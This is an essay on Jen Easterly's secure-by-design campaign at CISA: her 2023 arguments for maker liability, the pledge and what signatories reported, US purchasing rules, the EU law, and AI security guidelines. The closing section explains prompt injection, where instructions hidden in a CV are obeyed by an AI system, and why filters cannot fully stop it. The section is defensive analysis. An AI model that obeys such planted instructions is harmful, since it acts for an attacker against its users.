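# Jen Easterly's secure-by-design doctrine and its extension to AI systems

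## The 2023 speech and essay: why makers should answer for unsafe technology

Jen Easterly directed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defence agency, from July 2021 to January 2025. Her main campaign there, "secure by design", held that the companies that make technology, rather than the people and organizations that use it, should carry the main responsibility for its security, much as carmakers came to do for the safety of cars. A product is secure by design when its maker has built it to prevent whole kinds of security flaw before the sale. It is secure by default when it arrives with its protections switched on, at no extra charge and with no need for expert setup. Easterly made the case in an essay and a speech in February 2023, and Mitchell (2023) called it a doctrine on the day of the speech, in *CISA chief Easterly spells out ‘secure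 by design’ doctrine*.

Easterly had spent part of her career on the attacking side of cybersecurity. She served in the US Army, helped create US Cyber Command and became a senior leader in Tailored Access Operations, the National Security Agency's hacking team, according to the Blavatnik School of Government, where she is a visiting fellow. She also worked in the White House under George W. Bush and Barack Obama. She then ran the Morgan Stanley office that prepares the bank for disruptive incidents, and on 12 July 2021 the Senate unanimously confirmed her to lead CISA, according to her official biography (CISA, 2023). In January 2026 she became chief executive of RSAC, which runs the security industry's largest conference.

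Congress created CISA in 2018, mainly to advise, warn and coordinate. The agency can direct civilian federal agencies to repair their own systems. Under Easterly, it also began publishing a catalog of flaws that attackers were already using, which SecurityWeek's *Former CISA Director Jen Easterly Appointed CEO of RSAC* lists among her main achievements. But CISA has no general power to order a software company to change a product, so Easterly had to persuade companies to act voluntarily.

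### From flaw to patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in a product that an attacker can use. Typically, a programmer makes a mistake, the company ships it, and somebody notices months or years later. If a friendly researcher finds it, they tell the maker privately, and the maker writes a patch, a change issued after the sale that the customer usually has to install. Once the patch is published, attackers can compare the old code with the new to work out what the maker fixed, and then attack customers who haven't installed it. If an attacker finds the flaw first, the break-ins begin before any patch exists.

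Log4j, a free component inside many other products, shows how long this can take. After a severe flaw in it became public in December 2021, each company that had built Log4j into its software had to update that software before its customers could do anything. Cloudflare, which sells protection against such attacks, recalled that many took weeks or months. The maker of the faulty component does not always cause the delay. In Security Boulevard's *Innovation at the Expense of Cybersecurity?* (2023), a software supplier reported that when developers downloaded a component with a known vulnerability, a version without that vulnerability was available 96% of the time.

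Keeping up with patches has since become harder. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026), security executives said that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them. In 2023, Easterly objected that customers had so much to patch in the first place.

### Symptom and cause

Easterly and Eric Goldstein, who ran CISA's cybersecurity division, published the essay *Stop Passing the Buck on Cybersecurity* in Foreign Affairs on 1 February 2023. They wrote that Americans had come to accept that new software and devices would be "indefensible by design", a passage that Google (2023) quoted with approval. They argued that makers should take ownership of what happens to their customers instead of selling each product with "an implicit caveat emptor", or buyer beware. They wanted the government to define what secure products look like and then set increasingly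 strict requirements for the products it buys.

Easterly (2023) developed the argument in *Unsafe at Any CPU Speed*, a speech at Carnegie Mellon University on 27 February. She began with the Chinese balloon that a US fighter jet had shot down off South Carolina that month. The country had watched it for days, while Chinese intrusions into American networks, which she considered far more dangerous, rarely made the news. She called those intrusions "a symptom, rather than a cause" of the nation's weakness, which she blamed on unsafe technology products. People overlook this cause, she argued, because the damage comes in small pieces over a long time, as when a school district shuts down, a hospital diverts a patient, or a 160-year-old college closes after a ransomware attack.

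Taken literally, the claim about cause is too strong. A break-in needs an attacker as well as a flaw, and later in the speech Easterly asked listeners to look past a single "root cause" to the several factors behind a breach. The claim holds up better as one about what the United States can influence, which includes what American companies sell but not whether Chinese intelligence officers stop breaking in.

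Easterly then explained why nobody had done so, using an idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan. Vaughan studied the 1986 decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger and described a "normalization of deviance", in which people grow so used to breaking their own safety rules that they no longer notice. Easterly saw the same habit in the acceptance of products with hundreds or thousands of defects, in leaving security to small organizations and "IT people" with little influence, and in the silence that follows most intrusions. She saw the monthly "Patch Tuesday", when Microsoft and others release their fixes, as a sign of how ordinary the danger had become. The comparison is loose, because NASA had drifted from its own written rules, while software makers had never had a binding rule to break. Easterly had to measure their deviance against what "we would all think" proper.

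Easterly took the idea of the "accident boundary" from the safety researcher Richard Cook. It is the level of risk beyond which an organization has an accident. In security, organizations try to stay away from it by training staff to spot fraudulent emails, buying protective tools and adding a second step to logins. Easterly asked what happens if product design keeps an organization at that boundary no matter how much it spends. In that case, she argued, blaming the victim for a missed patch makes little sense, and responsibility should move to "those most capable and best positioned" to bear it.

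A company like Microsoft is usually both best placed to prevent a flaw in its software and able to pay for the consequences. The volunteers who maintained Log4j were best placed to prevent its flaw but had almost no capacity to pay for the damage. Easterly's examples are nearly all large manufacturers, and the argument is most convincing for them.

### The figures of 2023

Easterly's main evidence that makers could prevent flaws in bulk was memory safety. Programs written in C or C++ can read or write parts of a computer's memory that they should leave alone, and attackers use these errors to take control. Languages such as Rust, Go, Python and Java prevent most of them. She told the audience that around two-thirds of known software vulnerabilities were memory-safety errors, and that Google had found no such vulnerabilities in the Rust code of its Android phone system.

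The two-thirds figure is too high for software as a whole. Microsoft and Google had reported that memory-safety errors made up about 70% of serious flaws in their own large C and C++ codebases, but programmers already write most web applications in memory-safe languages. The figure also measures the share of flaws, which is a poor guide to the share of harm. Log4j is written in Java, one of the languages on Easterly's list, and memory safety did not prevent its flaw. Android's Rust code was still new and may have contained flaws that no one had found. Still, switching languages would be a large gain even if it removed only half of the dangerous errors in an operating system, and customers cannot make that switch for the maker.

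Easterly's second example was multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires another proof of identity besides a password. Apple reported that 95% of iCloud users had it. Twitter reported under 3%, and Microsoft reported about a quarter of its enterprise customers and a third of their administrator accounts. Easterly attributed Apple's higher rate to its decision to make MFA the default.

The figures cover different populations using different products, so they can't show on their own how much of the gap comes from the default. Google's experience also suggests that defaults matter. From 2021 it switched on two-step login for hundreds of millions of people, and it judged that only offering the option would have failed. A 2024 breach at the data company Snowflake showed the risk of leaving the choice to customers. Attackers with stolen passwords got into accounts where customers hadn't turned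 on MFA, which Snowflake didn't require, and the damage reached Ticketmaster, AT&T and Santander, as Vorthman recounts in *Cloud Providers Need To Shift To ‘Secure By Default’*.

### Who pays for a flaw

The economic argument predates the speech. Vagle (2020) wrote in *Cybersecurity and Moral Hazard* that makers of connected technology collect the rewards of risky innovation while users bear most of the cost. Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear the losses. A *Foreign Affairs* article, republished in part by the Washington think tank CNAS (2022), had already urged governments and large firms to take on some of the burden carried by individuals, small businesses and local governments.

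Suppose a maker sells a program with one serious flaw to 10,000 customers. The maker could have prevented the flaw with 400 hours of extra design work. Instead, it spends 150 hours writing a patch, and each customer spends 3 hours testing and installing it. Patching takes 30,150 hours in total, but the maker has an incentive to choose it because customers spend 30,000 of those hours.

That version overstates the case for prevention, since no maker knows in advance which 400 hours of work will prevent a serious flaw. If one such effort in 20 does, each prevented flaw takes 8,000 hours, still far less than patching. If only one in 100 does, it takes 40,000 hours, more than patching. The break-even point is near one in 75.

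But this leaves out the attacks. If 200 of the customers patch too late and each loses 500 hours to a break-in, the flaw wastes another 100,000 hours, and prevention saves more time than it takes even at one success in 300. Liability would make the maker pay for those lost hours. At one success in 20, the 400 hours of design work save the maker an expected 7.5 hours of patch-writing if it owes its customers nothing, and about 5,000 hours if it has to pay for the break-ins.

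The economic case depends heavily on the number of customers, so it is strong for widely used products and much weaker for specialist ones. With 50 customers instead of 10,000, everyone together would spend 300 hours on the patch, and 400 hours definitely spent on prevention would not be worth it unless a break-in were likely.

Dan Geer, a security researcher, reached the opposite conclusion from Easterly's. In a passage quoted by The New Republic, Geer called personal responsibility for internet safety "the worst choice, except for all the others". Geer warned that making manufacturers responsible would soon require a digital counterpart of the Food and Drug Administration, and that making internet providers responsible would mean letting them inspect everyone's traffic. The worked example shows that customers bear too much of the cost, but it leaves open whether a regulator could move that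 cost without creating others.

### The car comparison

Easterly's title plays on *Unsafe at Any Speed*, the 1965 book by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader. Nader first made the book's argument in a 1959 magazine piece, which The Nation has since republished as *The Article That Launched the Consumer-Rights Movement* (1959). He wrote that studies of road deaths looked at drivers and ignored the steering wheels, dashboards and door latches that injured people. He argued that drivers would always make mistakes, and that policing them and urging them to be careful had limited effect. His remedy was to design cars so that people survived the mistakes, or in his words "to make accidents safe".

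Easterly applied the history of car safety to software almost point by point. For the first half of the twentieth century, people blamed crashes on bad drivers, as they now blame a breach on the company that missed a patch. Today nobody would buy a car without seat belts and airbags or agree to pay extra for them, yet software companies sell basic protections as expensive add-ons. She also drew on liability law, which generally holds the producer responsible for a defective car part even when a driver's error exposes the defect. She cited the lawsuits against Takata, whose faulty airbags caused more than 30 deaths, often after minor collisions.

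Two years before Easterly drew the parallel, an article in The Hill (2021) had likened the technology industry's position to that of carmakers 60 years earlier. The comparison is still in use. In November 2026, Zabierek and Lord (2026), two former leaders of the secure-by-design campaign at CISA, based the case for their new nonprofit on it in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*.

Car safety technology has a good record. In 2015 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, estimated that it had saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts. NHTSA calculated how many more people would have died in the crashes that happened if the vehicles had lacked this equipment. It did not account for any effect the equipment had on how people drove.

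The economist Sam Peltzman raised that question in 1975, in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*. Drivers who feel safer may drive faster or pay less attention, and Peltzman concluded that this had cancelled out the gains of the early federal standards and shifted some of the danger from people in cars to pedestrians. Later work has mostly found a smaller effect, which lowers the estimate of lives saved but doesn't reduce it to zero. A 2003 study by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that American states' seat-belt laws reduced deaths, though by less than the government had claimed, and found no significant sign of riskier driving.

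In software, the main worry is that attackers will adapt. An airbag doesn't change the physics of a crash, but a criminal who meets a new defence looks for a way around it. According to figures published by Google, text-message MFA can block all automated attacks and 99% of bulk phishing, the fraudulent messages sent to thousands of people at once, but only 66% of attacks aimed at a particular person. Defaults work best against attackers who have many other targets. Easterly's claim that better products would make life harder for adversaries still holds, but the safety record of cars is no guide to how much harder.

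Measurement is a more serious gap. According to LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*, the United States records every fatal crash, including the time, the weather and whether anyone had been drinking, which is how NHTSA could estimate that 36,650 people died on the country's roads in 2018. Nobody could produce a similar estimate for software. Easterly conceded that many cyberattacks, if not most, go unreported and that their toll is very hard to measure.

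The Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, took up this point in its reply to the essay. It welcomed the call for a new model and agreed that incentives were the problem. But where Easterly and Goldstein had written that government compelled car-safety measures with "proven better outcomes", the group objected that there was virtually no evidence that existing cybersecurity regulation worked, let alone at a reasonable cost. It added that securing power grids and pipelines would not be as simple as buckling a seat belt. The group also thought the focus on products was too narrow, since attacks are cheap, the authorities prosecute under 1% of cybercriminals, and the weakest part of a car has always been the driver.

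The demand for evidence is fair, but the group's own alternative, a set of handbooks on cyber risk for company boards, is less well supported than the reply suggests. Its most striking figure, 85% fewer incidents for chief executives who follow the principles, is a research prediction, not a count of actual incidents. A handbook for directors also doesn't help a household or a small clinic, the customers Easterly was most concerned about.

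Software also differs from cars, which are more or less finished when they leave the factory, because it changes every few weeks and customers connect it to other systems and configure it in ways its maker never sees. In the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, attackers obtained tens of millions of customer records through a combination of a weakness in Amazon's cloud service and the bank's own trouble configuring it, according to Schneier on Security's *The Misaligned Incentives for Cloud Security* (2021). Dividing the blame there is much harder than with an exploding airbag. Old systems add to the difficulty. A witness before the House Homeland Security Committee (2024) contrasted the "elegant vision" of secure by design with legacy hardware and trillions of lines of existing code.

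Seat belts fit Easterly's argument less neatly than she suggested. Federal rules required them in new cars from 1968, but only about one in seven Americans wore one in the early 1980s, and use rose after states began to require it. A driver has to fasten a seat belt, much as a customer has to switch on MFA when it is optional. Airbags are a better model for secure by default because they need nothing from the driver.

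### What would make companies do it

Pressure from laws, lawsuits and customers, rather than persuasion, made cars safer. Within about a year of Nader's book, the United States had two car-safety laws and a new agency, according to Computer Weekly, which also credits decades of customer pressure. Lawsuits also pushed carmakers to make changes such as moving fuel tanks to safer places. Congress set up the agency in 1966 to force safer technology through rules, but after heavy defeats in court it had largely turned to recalling defective cars by the mid-1980s, according to Mashaw and Harfst's *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*. A recall repairs a car after it is sold, so it is more like a patch than secure design, except that the carmaker pays for the work.

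Easterly called regulation a useful tool but "not a panacea", and put more weight on the government's power as a buyer. A 2021 executive order had already led to security requirements for federal contractors, and she wanted those extended. Using purchasing rules requires little new law. The rules apply only to companies that want federal business, though large software makers generally sell the same product to everyone.

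Easterly's speech went further on liability than the essay, which had discussed companies' responsibility without spelling out a legal duty. She wanted legislation to stop makers from disclaiming liability by contract, as they do in terms that customers accept without reading. She also wanted higher standards of care for software in specific parts of critical infrastructure, and a safe harbor to shield companies from liability if they "securely develop and maintain" their products. She acknowledged that no maker can prevent every vulnerability. Without a safe harbor, careful companies would therefore face the same lawsuits as careless ones.

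Such a law is difficult to write because, whichever branch of law it starts from, it has to answer the question "How buggy is too buggy?", in the words of a paper summarized in Schneier on Security's *On Software Liabilities* (2024). According to the paper, existing frameworks for secure development describe how a company should work, whereas liability should begin with the product. Easterly's safe harbor rewards good practice, so it still needs a separate test of when a product is defective. In *Lemons and Liability*, Woods (2023) illustrated for an audience of security professionals how makers go on selling bad products if they face no liability and stop making new ones if they face too much. The Atlantic Council's *Design questions in the software liability debate* (2024) traces these arguments back over decades, so Easterly was reviving a proposal that had already failed to become law.

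The White House briefly backed the idea. *Tech manufacturers are leaving the door open for Chinese hacking, Easterly warns*, published by The Record, described it as unclear how the government would enforce her demands, but reported that Easterly told the press after the speech that some of them would appear in the coming National Cybersecurity Strategy. The strategy, published in March 2023, called for shifting liability onto companies that fail to take reasonable precautions, but Congress passed no such law. In February 2025, with a new administration in office, Dempsey (2025) wrote in *The MAGA Case for Software Liability* that one would normally assume the idea was dead, but argued that it deserved to survive. Easterly, by then out of government, wrote in Foreign Affairs in October 2025 that the United States still had no enforceable baseline for software security and no penalties for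 insecure products, which made unsafe design "a rational business choice". While she ran CISA, the agency could, on its own authority, only publish principles and ask companies to sign a pledge.

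## The principles and the pledge: what software makers were asked to do and what they did

In April 2023, six weeks after Easterly's speech, her agency turned the argument into recommendations for companies. Ten agencies signed CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023): CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI from the United States, two from New Zealand, and one each from Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. CISA noted the following week that this was a record for one of its documents. A revised edition in October had 18 signatories, after agencies from the Czech Republic, Israel, Japan, Norway, Singapore and South Korea joined, along with a network of incident-response teams in the Americas. The guide had no legal force, but it gave companies that sell the same software everywhere one set of recommendations from 13 countries.

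### Three principles

The first principle is that makers should take ownership of their customers' security outcomes. That means building the product to resist attack, delivering it with safe settings, and including protections such as MFA and activity logs in the base price. The October edition of CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* describes a common failure, in which a maker learns that one part of its product mishandles what users type, repairs that part, and then hears from researchers or attackers that other parts have the same flaw. The agencies wanted makers to change the shared code so that the flaw could not occur anywhere. They also wanted makers to judge themselves by how customers fared, not only by their own effort.

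The agencies particularly disliked the "hardening guide", a list of settings that customers have to change to make a product safe. Many customers don't know the guide exists, and others lack the expertise to follow it. The agencies instead proposed that products arrive locked down, with a "loosening guide" that explains the risk of relaxing each setting. They also asked makers to watch how customers installed their products, and to keep warning any administrator who had not turned on MFA, much as a car chimes at a driver without a seat belt.

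The second principle, "radical transparency", asked software makers to publish information they usually keep private, such as the share of customers using MFA, the share running the latest version, and the kinds of flaws they keep finding. Companies often object that this information would help attackers. The agencies replied that attackers were "doing just fine" without it, but gave no figures. A harder problem is that a company that searches its own code thoroughly will report more flaws and may look worse than a careless rival. The agencies warned readers not to treat a high count as a bad sign, but buyers have few other numbers to go by.

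Under the third principle, "lead from the top", a company makes a senior executive responsible for product security. The company also reports on product security to its board and in its annual financial report, and ties pay and promotion to it. A senior executive can delay a launch to fix a design weakness, which the engineer who finds it can rarely do.

The revision ran to 36 pages, up from 14, and Wheeler, of the Open Source Security Foundation, attributed most of the growth to added detail. Companies had asked what the principles meant in practice, so the agencies listed evidence a software maker could publish for each principle. They conceded that smaller makers might struggle with many of the suggestions. They also extended the principles to makers of AI systems.

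The agencies also changed their position on add-on defences for old C and C++ code. In April they had written that these were "insufficient to be viewed as secure-by-design". In October they called them potentially helpful in the short term, while still recommending memory-safe languages. They also became firmer on price, calling security without extra charge a right, where they had earlier described it as "closer to the standard every customer should expect".

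### Seven goals and one year

The 36-page guide had no deadlines, so a company could agree with all of it without taking any specific action. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge*, launched on 8 May 2024 with 68 companies, narrowed the recommendations to seven goals and gave each signatory a year. It covers business software, including cloud services. It does not cover consumer products or physical devices, but companies may include them. Signatories promise a "good-faith effort" and should publish any measurable progress within a year of signing. If they make none, CISA encourages them to tell it what they tried and what got in the way, and to publish their approach so others can learn from it.

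The MFA goal is to increase customers' use of MFA. A company can show progress with figures on how many customers use it or by changing the product, for instance by turning MFA on by default. CISA interprets "measurable" generously and also accepts work on industry standards as evidence if the company explains how that work will lead to measurable progress.

A default password is the same on every copy of a product, so an attacker who has read the manual can get into any copy whose owner never changed it. A maker can reduce the use of default passwords by giving each copy its own random password or making the installer choose one. It could show progress through a fall in the number of products with default passwords or a count of customers moved off them. Britain went further with a law banning such passwords on consumer smart devices, which took effect nine days before the pledge's launch.

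For the third goal, companies choose at least one class of vulnerability and try to reduce it across their products. SQL injection is a typical choice. An attacker types a database command into a form that expects something like a name, and a badly written program passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the program's own command separately from the user's text, so the database never treats the text as an instruction. In late 2024, Easterly pointed out in *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem* that the research organization MITRE had named 13 "unforgivable" software defects in 2007, and that ten of them were still on its list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. A company can show progress by analyzing its own flaws over time, but CISA also accepts a published plan, so a signatory can meet this goal before it has removed any flaws.

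The patching goal is about getting patches installed after a maker releases them. Makers can turn on automatic updates, and cloud providers can install the patch themselves. Evidence of progress includes the percentage of customers running each version.

The remaining three goals concern information. By the end of the year, each signatory should have a vulnerability disclosure policy. Under that policy, the company should let the public test its products, promise not to sue people who do so in good faith, provide a place to report flaws, and allow testers to publish their findings once it has had time to respond. Its entries in the public catalog of software flaws, known as CVEs, should identify the type of flaw and the affected product. It should promptly file an entry for at least every serious flaw that customers need to patch or that attackers are already using. Outsiders can check whether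 a company has met these two goals.

The last goal is to help customers find evidence of intrusions, mainly by giving them logs of sign-ins, data access and changed settings. Cloud companies can show progress by keeping the logs for a set period, such as six months, at no extra charge. CISA had in mind a 2023 case in which Chinese hackers read email at several organizations that used Microsoft's cloud. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it paid for a more expensive tier of logging. Microsoft then agreed to give other customers many of the same logs for free.

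### What the signatories reported

The list of signatories grew quickly. Easterly counted more than 250 by late 2024, and CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* later listed 267. The agency's list had reached 367 by June 2026, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026). The 267 signers included Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cisco and IBM, but not Oracle or SAP, two of the largest makers of business software. Many of the others, such as CrowdStrike and Zscaler, sell security products, so a public promise about security is also good advertising for them.

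Far fewer appear to have reported results. In June 2025, a year after the launch, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* linked to material from ten companies. Even if all ten were among the original 68, whose year was up, they would make up only 15% of that group. But the list was incomplete, as it omitted Okta and Sophos, which Bright Defense recounts had also described their progress. Sophos said in July 2025 that it had made progress on all seven goals but had not fully met every one.

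Snowflake is a useful example for MFA because its customers had suffered from the lack of it in the 2024 breach. *Snowflake Will Block Single-Factor Password Authentication by November 2025*, one of the company's reports on CISA's list, sets out a plan in three stages. From April 2025, people who signed in with a password would need MFA if their organization had not set its own login policy. In August the requirement would extend to organizations that had. In November Snowflake would block all password-only logins, including those used by automated programs. This is about as strong as a response to the MFA goal can be, since customers cannot opt out. But the report announces a future change, and the breach had already given Snowflake a powerful reason to make it. The pledge probably did more to get the timetable published than to bring about the change.

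Microsoft's case has the same difficulty. Easterly praised its Secure Future Initiative as an achievement of the campaign, but Microsoft had started it in November 2023, six months before the pledge. In April 2025 the company reported that it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on the work for 11 months. That figure measures effort, but under the first principle, companies are supposed to measure what happens to customers.

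Ivanti also signed the pledge. In January 2025 it disclosed that attackers were breaking into customers' networks by exploiting a memory-safety error in its remote-access product, one of the classes of error that CISA names under the third goal. Nobody could have rewritten an old product in the few months since the pledge began, so the incident isn't evidence of bad faith. But a buyer who took the signature as a sign that the product was safe would have been misled.

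### A promise without an auditor

When the pledge appeared, ITPro's *Nearly 70 software vendors sign up to CISA’s cyber resilience program* pointed out that the goals were not legally binding and that CISA could do little if companies worked only on the ones they liked. CISA's pledge page states that the agency "does not enforce nor verify adherence". Signatories can also choose which products to start with and how to measure progress, so two companies' reports may have almost nothing in common. An industry coalition was pleased that CISA had taken its feedback, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Promotes Secure by Design Principles with Industry Pledge*. That consultation may help explain why so many companies signed and why the terms are so loose.

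Easterly defended the pledge by arguing that each new signatory raises the standard for the whole industry, and that software will not get safer "until we demand it". CISA followed the pledge with a guide for software buyers in August 2024. Bright Defense, which sells security reviews of suppliers and so has a commercial interest, suggests that buyers ask signatories what has changed since they signed, and ask other suppliers why they haven't signed.

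This defence works well for a large bank, which can write a supplier's public promise into a contract and enforce it. It does much less for the school districts and small clinics that Easterly was most worried about, which usually accept whatever terms they are offered. They benefit mainly when a maker changes the product for everyone, as Snowflake planned to do. The pledge is also more useful for goals that outsiders can check. Anyone can see whether a company has published a disclosure policy or left its flaw records incomplete, but only the company knows how many of its customers use MFA.

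### Liability and federal purchasing

The Biden administration meant the voluntary campaign to accompany stronger measures. Its National Cybersecurity Strategy, published three days after Easterly's speech, proposed a liability law with the three elements she had called for, as Lawfare summarized it. The strategy also addressed a case her speech had left open, proposing that open-source developers should not be liable when a company builds their work into a product it sells, according to a passage quoted in Pillsbury's *Biden Administration Proposes Cyber Strategy Shift*. Under that approach, liability for Log4j would fall on the companies that built it into their products rather than on its volunteer developers. Congress never took up the plan, so federal purchasing became the main source of pressure.

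*Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022) had already required federal agencies to use only software whose makers attested that they followed secure development practices. Young, who directed the White House budget office, let makers attest for themselves in most cases. A maker that could not attest to every practice could still sell to the government if it explained how it was managing the risk and drew up a plan to adopt the missing practices. Young ordered agencies and makers to keep those explanations from the public, the opposite of the radical transparency that CISA recommended seven months later. CISA did not finish the standard attestation form until March 2024, and the last deadline for collecting it was that September.

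In January 2025, four days before leaving office, President Biden tried to add checks to software suppliers' attestations through an executive order. *Strengthening and Promoting Innovation in the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025) acknowledged that some suppliers promised to follow good practices "yet do not fix well-known exploitable vulnerabilities". Under the order, suppliers would send CISA evidence with their attestations, and CISA would test a sample. The National Cyber Director would publish the results with the suppliers' names and could refer failures to the Attorney General. The attestations would then have had an auditor and a threat of punishment, both of which the pledge lacked.

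Trump (2025) deleted the passage in June, less than five months after it was issued, in *Executive Order 14306*. He kept the work to update the government's guide to secure development, and told officials to take steps toward requiring, by January 2027, security labels on the internet-connected consumer devices the government buys. According to *Software De-Simplified* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, many in industry took the deletion as a sign that the new administration disliked the attestation form.

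*Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026) withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026, some 16 months after the last deadline. Vought, Young's successor at the budget office, called it "unproven and burdensome" and objected that it put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Each agency now sets its own requirements and may keep using the form.

Vought's criticism is partly fair. An attestation describes how a company works, and a company can follow every listed practice and still ship a dangerous flaw. Biden had conceded much the same point in his order. But Vought gave no figures for the burden, and the rule had hardly been in force long enough for anyone to measure its effect. Letting each agency decide also weakens the government's power as a buyer, which Easterly had relied on more than regulation. A supplier that would change its product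 for the whole federal government may not change it for one department.

Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who had helped lead CISA's campaign, resigned in April 2025, three months after Easterly left. CISA was still inviting companies to join the pledge in January 2026, and the longer list in June suggests that companies were still joining. But pressing several hundred companies for evidence takes far more staff than keeping a list.

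### The European law

The 2023 guide cited the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, then a proposal, as reflecting the same thinking. The Act became law in December 2024 and turns much of the pledge into legal duties. Makers may not sell a product in the EU with a known vulnerability that attackers could exploit. They must deliver it with secure default settings, accept reports of flaws, and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. The Act covers hardware and software, including the consumer devices that the pledge leaves out, but mostly excludes cloud services that are not part of a product.

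Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products, and to send a fuller report within 72 hours. Most of the other requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater, and authorities can also order a product off the market.

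Makers of most products may still declare their own compliance, much as American suppliers did under Young's rule, but European authorities can check the declaration and punish a false one. American companies that sell in Europe must also comply. Maintaining a separate, less secure version for American customers is expensive, so many of those customers will probably benefit too.

The EU has also gone further on liability than the United States. A separate directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, holds makers liable for harm that defective software does to individuals, and they cannot escape this liability by contract. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the losses of an organization, such as a hospital that has to close its emergency room after a ransomware attack.

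## AI makers as manufacturers: who is responsible when an AI system is insecure

Easterly applied her argument to AI two months after the Carnegie Mellon speech. On 27 April 2023 she told a House subcommittee that the country faced two "epoch-defining" challenges, China and artificial intelligence, according to the transcript in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *CISA 2025* (2023). She said AI needed "the right controls and guardrails", just as other technology had to be built with security in mind. She was also uneasy that companies "whose job it is to maximize profits" were building AI, whereas nuclear weapons had been built by governments that had good reasons not to use them.

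She told the same hearing that she was not a technical expert on AI, and her firmest statement there about responsibility was about technology in general: "The complexity needs to be put on the provider". In May, CIO Dive reported that she had warned against "making some of the mistakes with artificial intelligence that we've made with technology", meaning putting speed to market ahead of safety. She was most direct in an interview on 27 November 2023, quoted in Fox News' *US cybersecurity official urges safeguards artificial intelligence threats moving too fast*. She said people had come to accept products that leave the factory full of flaws for consumers to patch, and "We can't live in that world with AI".

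After leaving government, Easterly spoke less about AI makers' duties. On a Just Security podcast in mid-2025, she repeated her call for software liability with a safe harbor, without singling out AI. At a Lawfare event that autumn, she talked about using AI to secure software (Friedman, 2025, *Easterly emphasizes power of artificial intelligence for software security*). Enterprise Security Tech quoted her as saying that her hopes for AI depend on whether people build, deploy and govern it "in a secure way". She did not explain in any of these remarks how to divide responsibility between the company that trains a model and the company that builds a product on it, though her agency's publications went further.

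### What CISA published

In August 2023, CISA specialists Lai and Spring argued in *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception* that AI "is a type of software system" and that its makers should start with the security practices they already know. They wanted AI flaws recorded in the same public catalog as other flaws. They also wanted makers to list models and their training data among a product's components, and to use memory-safe languages for programs that open model files. An attacker who wants to change a model's output can try to fool the model or use a well-known flaw to break into the computer it runs on, so Lai and Spring thought that defences specific to AI mattered mainly once the ordinary ones were in place. They conceded that some problems would remain, such as images designed to hide an object from a security camera's software.

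CISA released a roadmap for its own AI work in November 2023, with securing AI systems as one of five lines of effort. Later that month, it joined Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which led the work, in publishing the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*. Agencies from 18 countries endorsed them. In her official statement in NCSC's *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security*, Easterly called them "a key milestone" and praised the international unity behind them. The guidelines are voluntary, and CISA (2023) stressed that they apply to every kind of AI system, not just the most advanced.

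The full text, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2023) also published, follows an AI system through four stages:

- **Design.** The maker decides whether AI suits the task at all, works out how an attacker might abuse the system, and restricts the actions that the AI can trigger.
- **Development.** The maker checks where its models, data and code come from, and keeps records of the training data and the standing instructions given to the model.
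- **Deployment.** The maker protects the model from theft and tampering, attacks it in tests before release, and gives customers security logs at no extra charge.
- **Operation.** The maker watches what goes into and comes out of the system, updates it automatically, and shares what it learns from incidents.

AI differs from other software in how it responds to updates. A change to a model or its data can alter behaviour that the maker never meant to touch, so the agencies advised makers to treat major updates as new versions and let customers try them first.

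The agencies placed responsibility on the "provider", meaning whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A company that builds a product on another company's model is both a provider to its customers and a user of the model. The agencies wrote that such companies and their customers usually can't see enough of a system to judge its risks, so each provider should take responsibility for the security of everyone further down the chain. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's commentary, *CISA, UK NCSC, and 17 Other Countries Issue Landmark Joint Guidelines* (2023), linked this to the National Cybersecurity Strategy's aim of moving responsibility from users to producers.

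As an exception, a provider that cannot remove a risk should tell users about it and advise them on using the system securely. This exception would seldom matter much in ordinary software, because a maker can usually repair a known flaw, but it covers one of the most serious flaws in AI systems.

### Flaws without a patch

Many of the pledge's goals apply to an AI product unchanged. It has logins, default settings and activity logs like any other software, and researchers need somewhere to report its flaws. But a model's behaviour comes from training, so when the model does something dangerous, there may be no faulty line of code to correct.

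Prompt injection is the clearest case. An attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a job applicant's CV, and the system follows them. It resembles SQL injection, which programmers can prevent by keeping the program's command separate from the user's text. In December 2025, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* why that remedy isn't available for language models. A language model receives the builder's instructions and other people's text together and predicts the next token, a word or part of a word. It has no reliable way to separate the instructions it should follow from the rest of the text.

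David C concluded that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. Makers can train models to prioritize their instructions, mark outside text as untrusted, or try to detect attacks. These measures make attacks harder, but a filter that looks for known phrases will miss the many ways of rewording them. David C advised buyers to be wary of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable for it.

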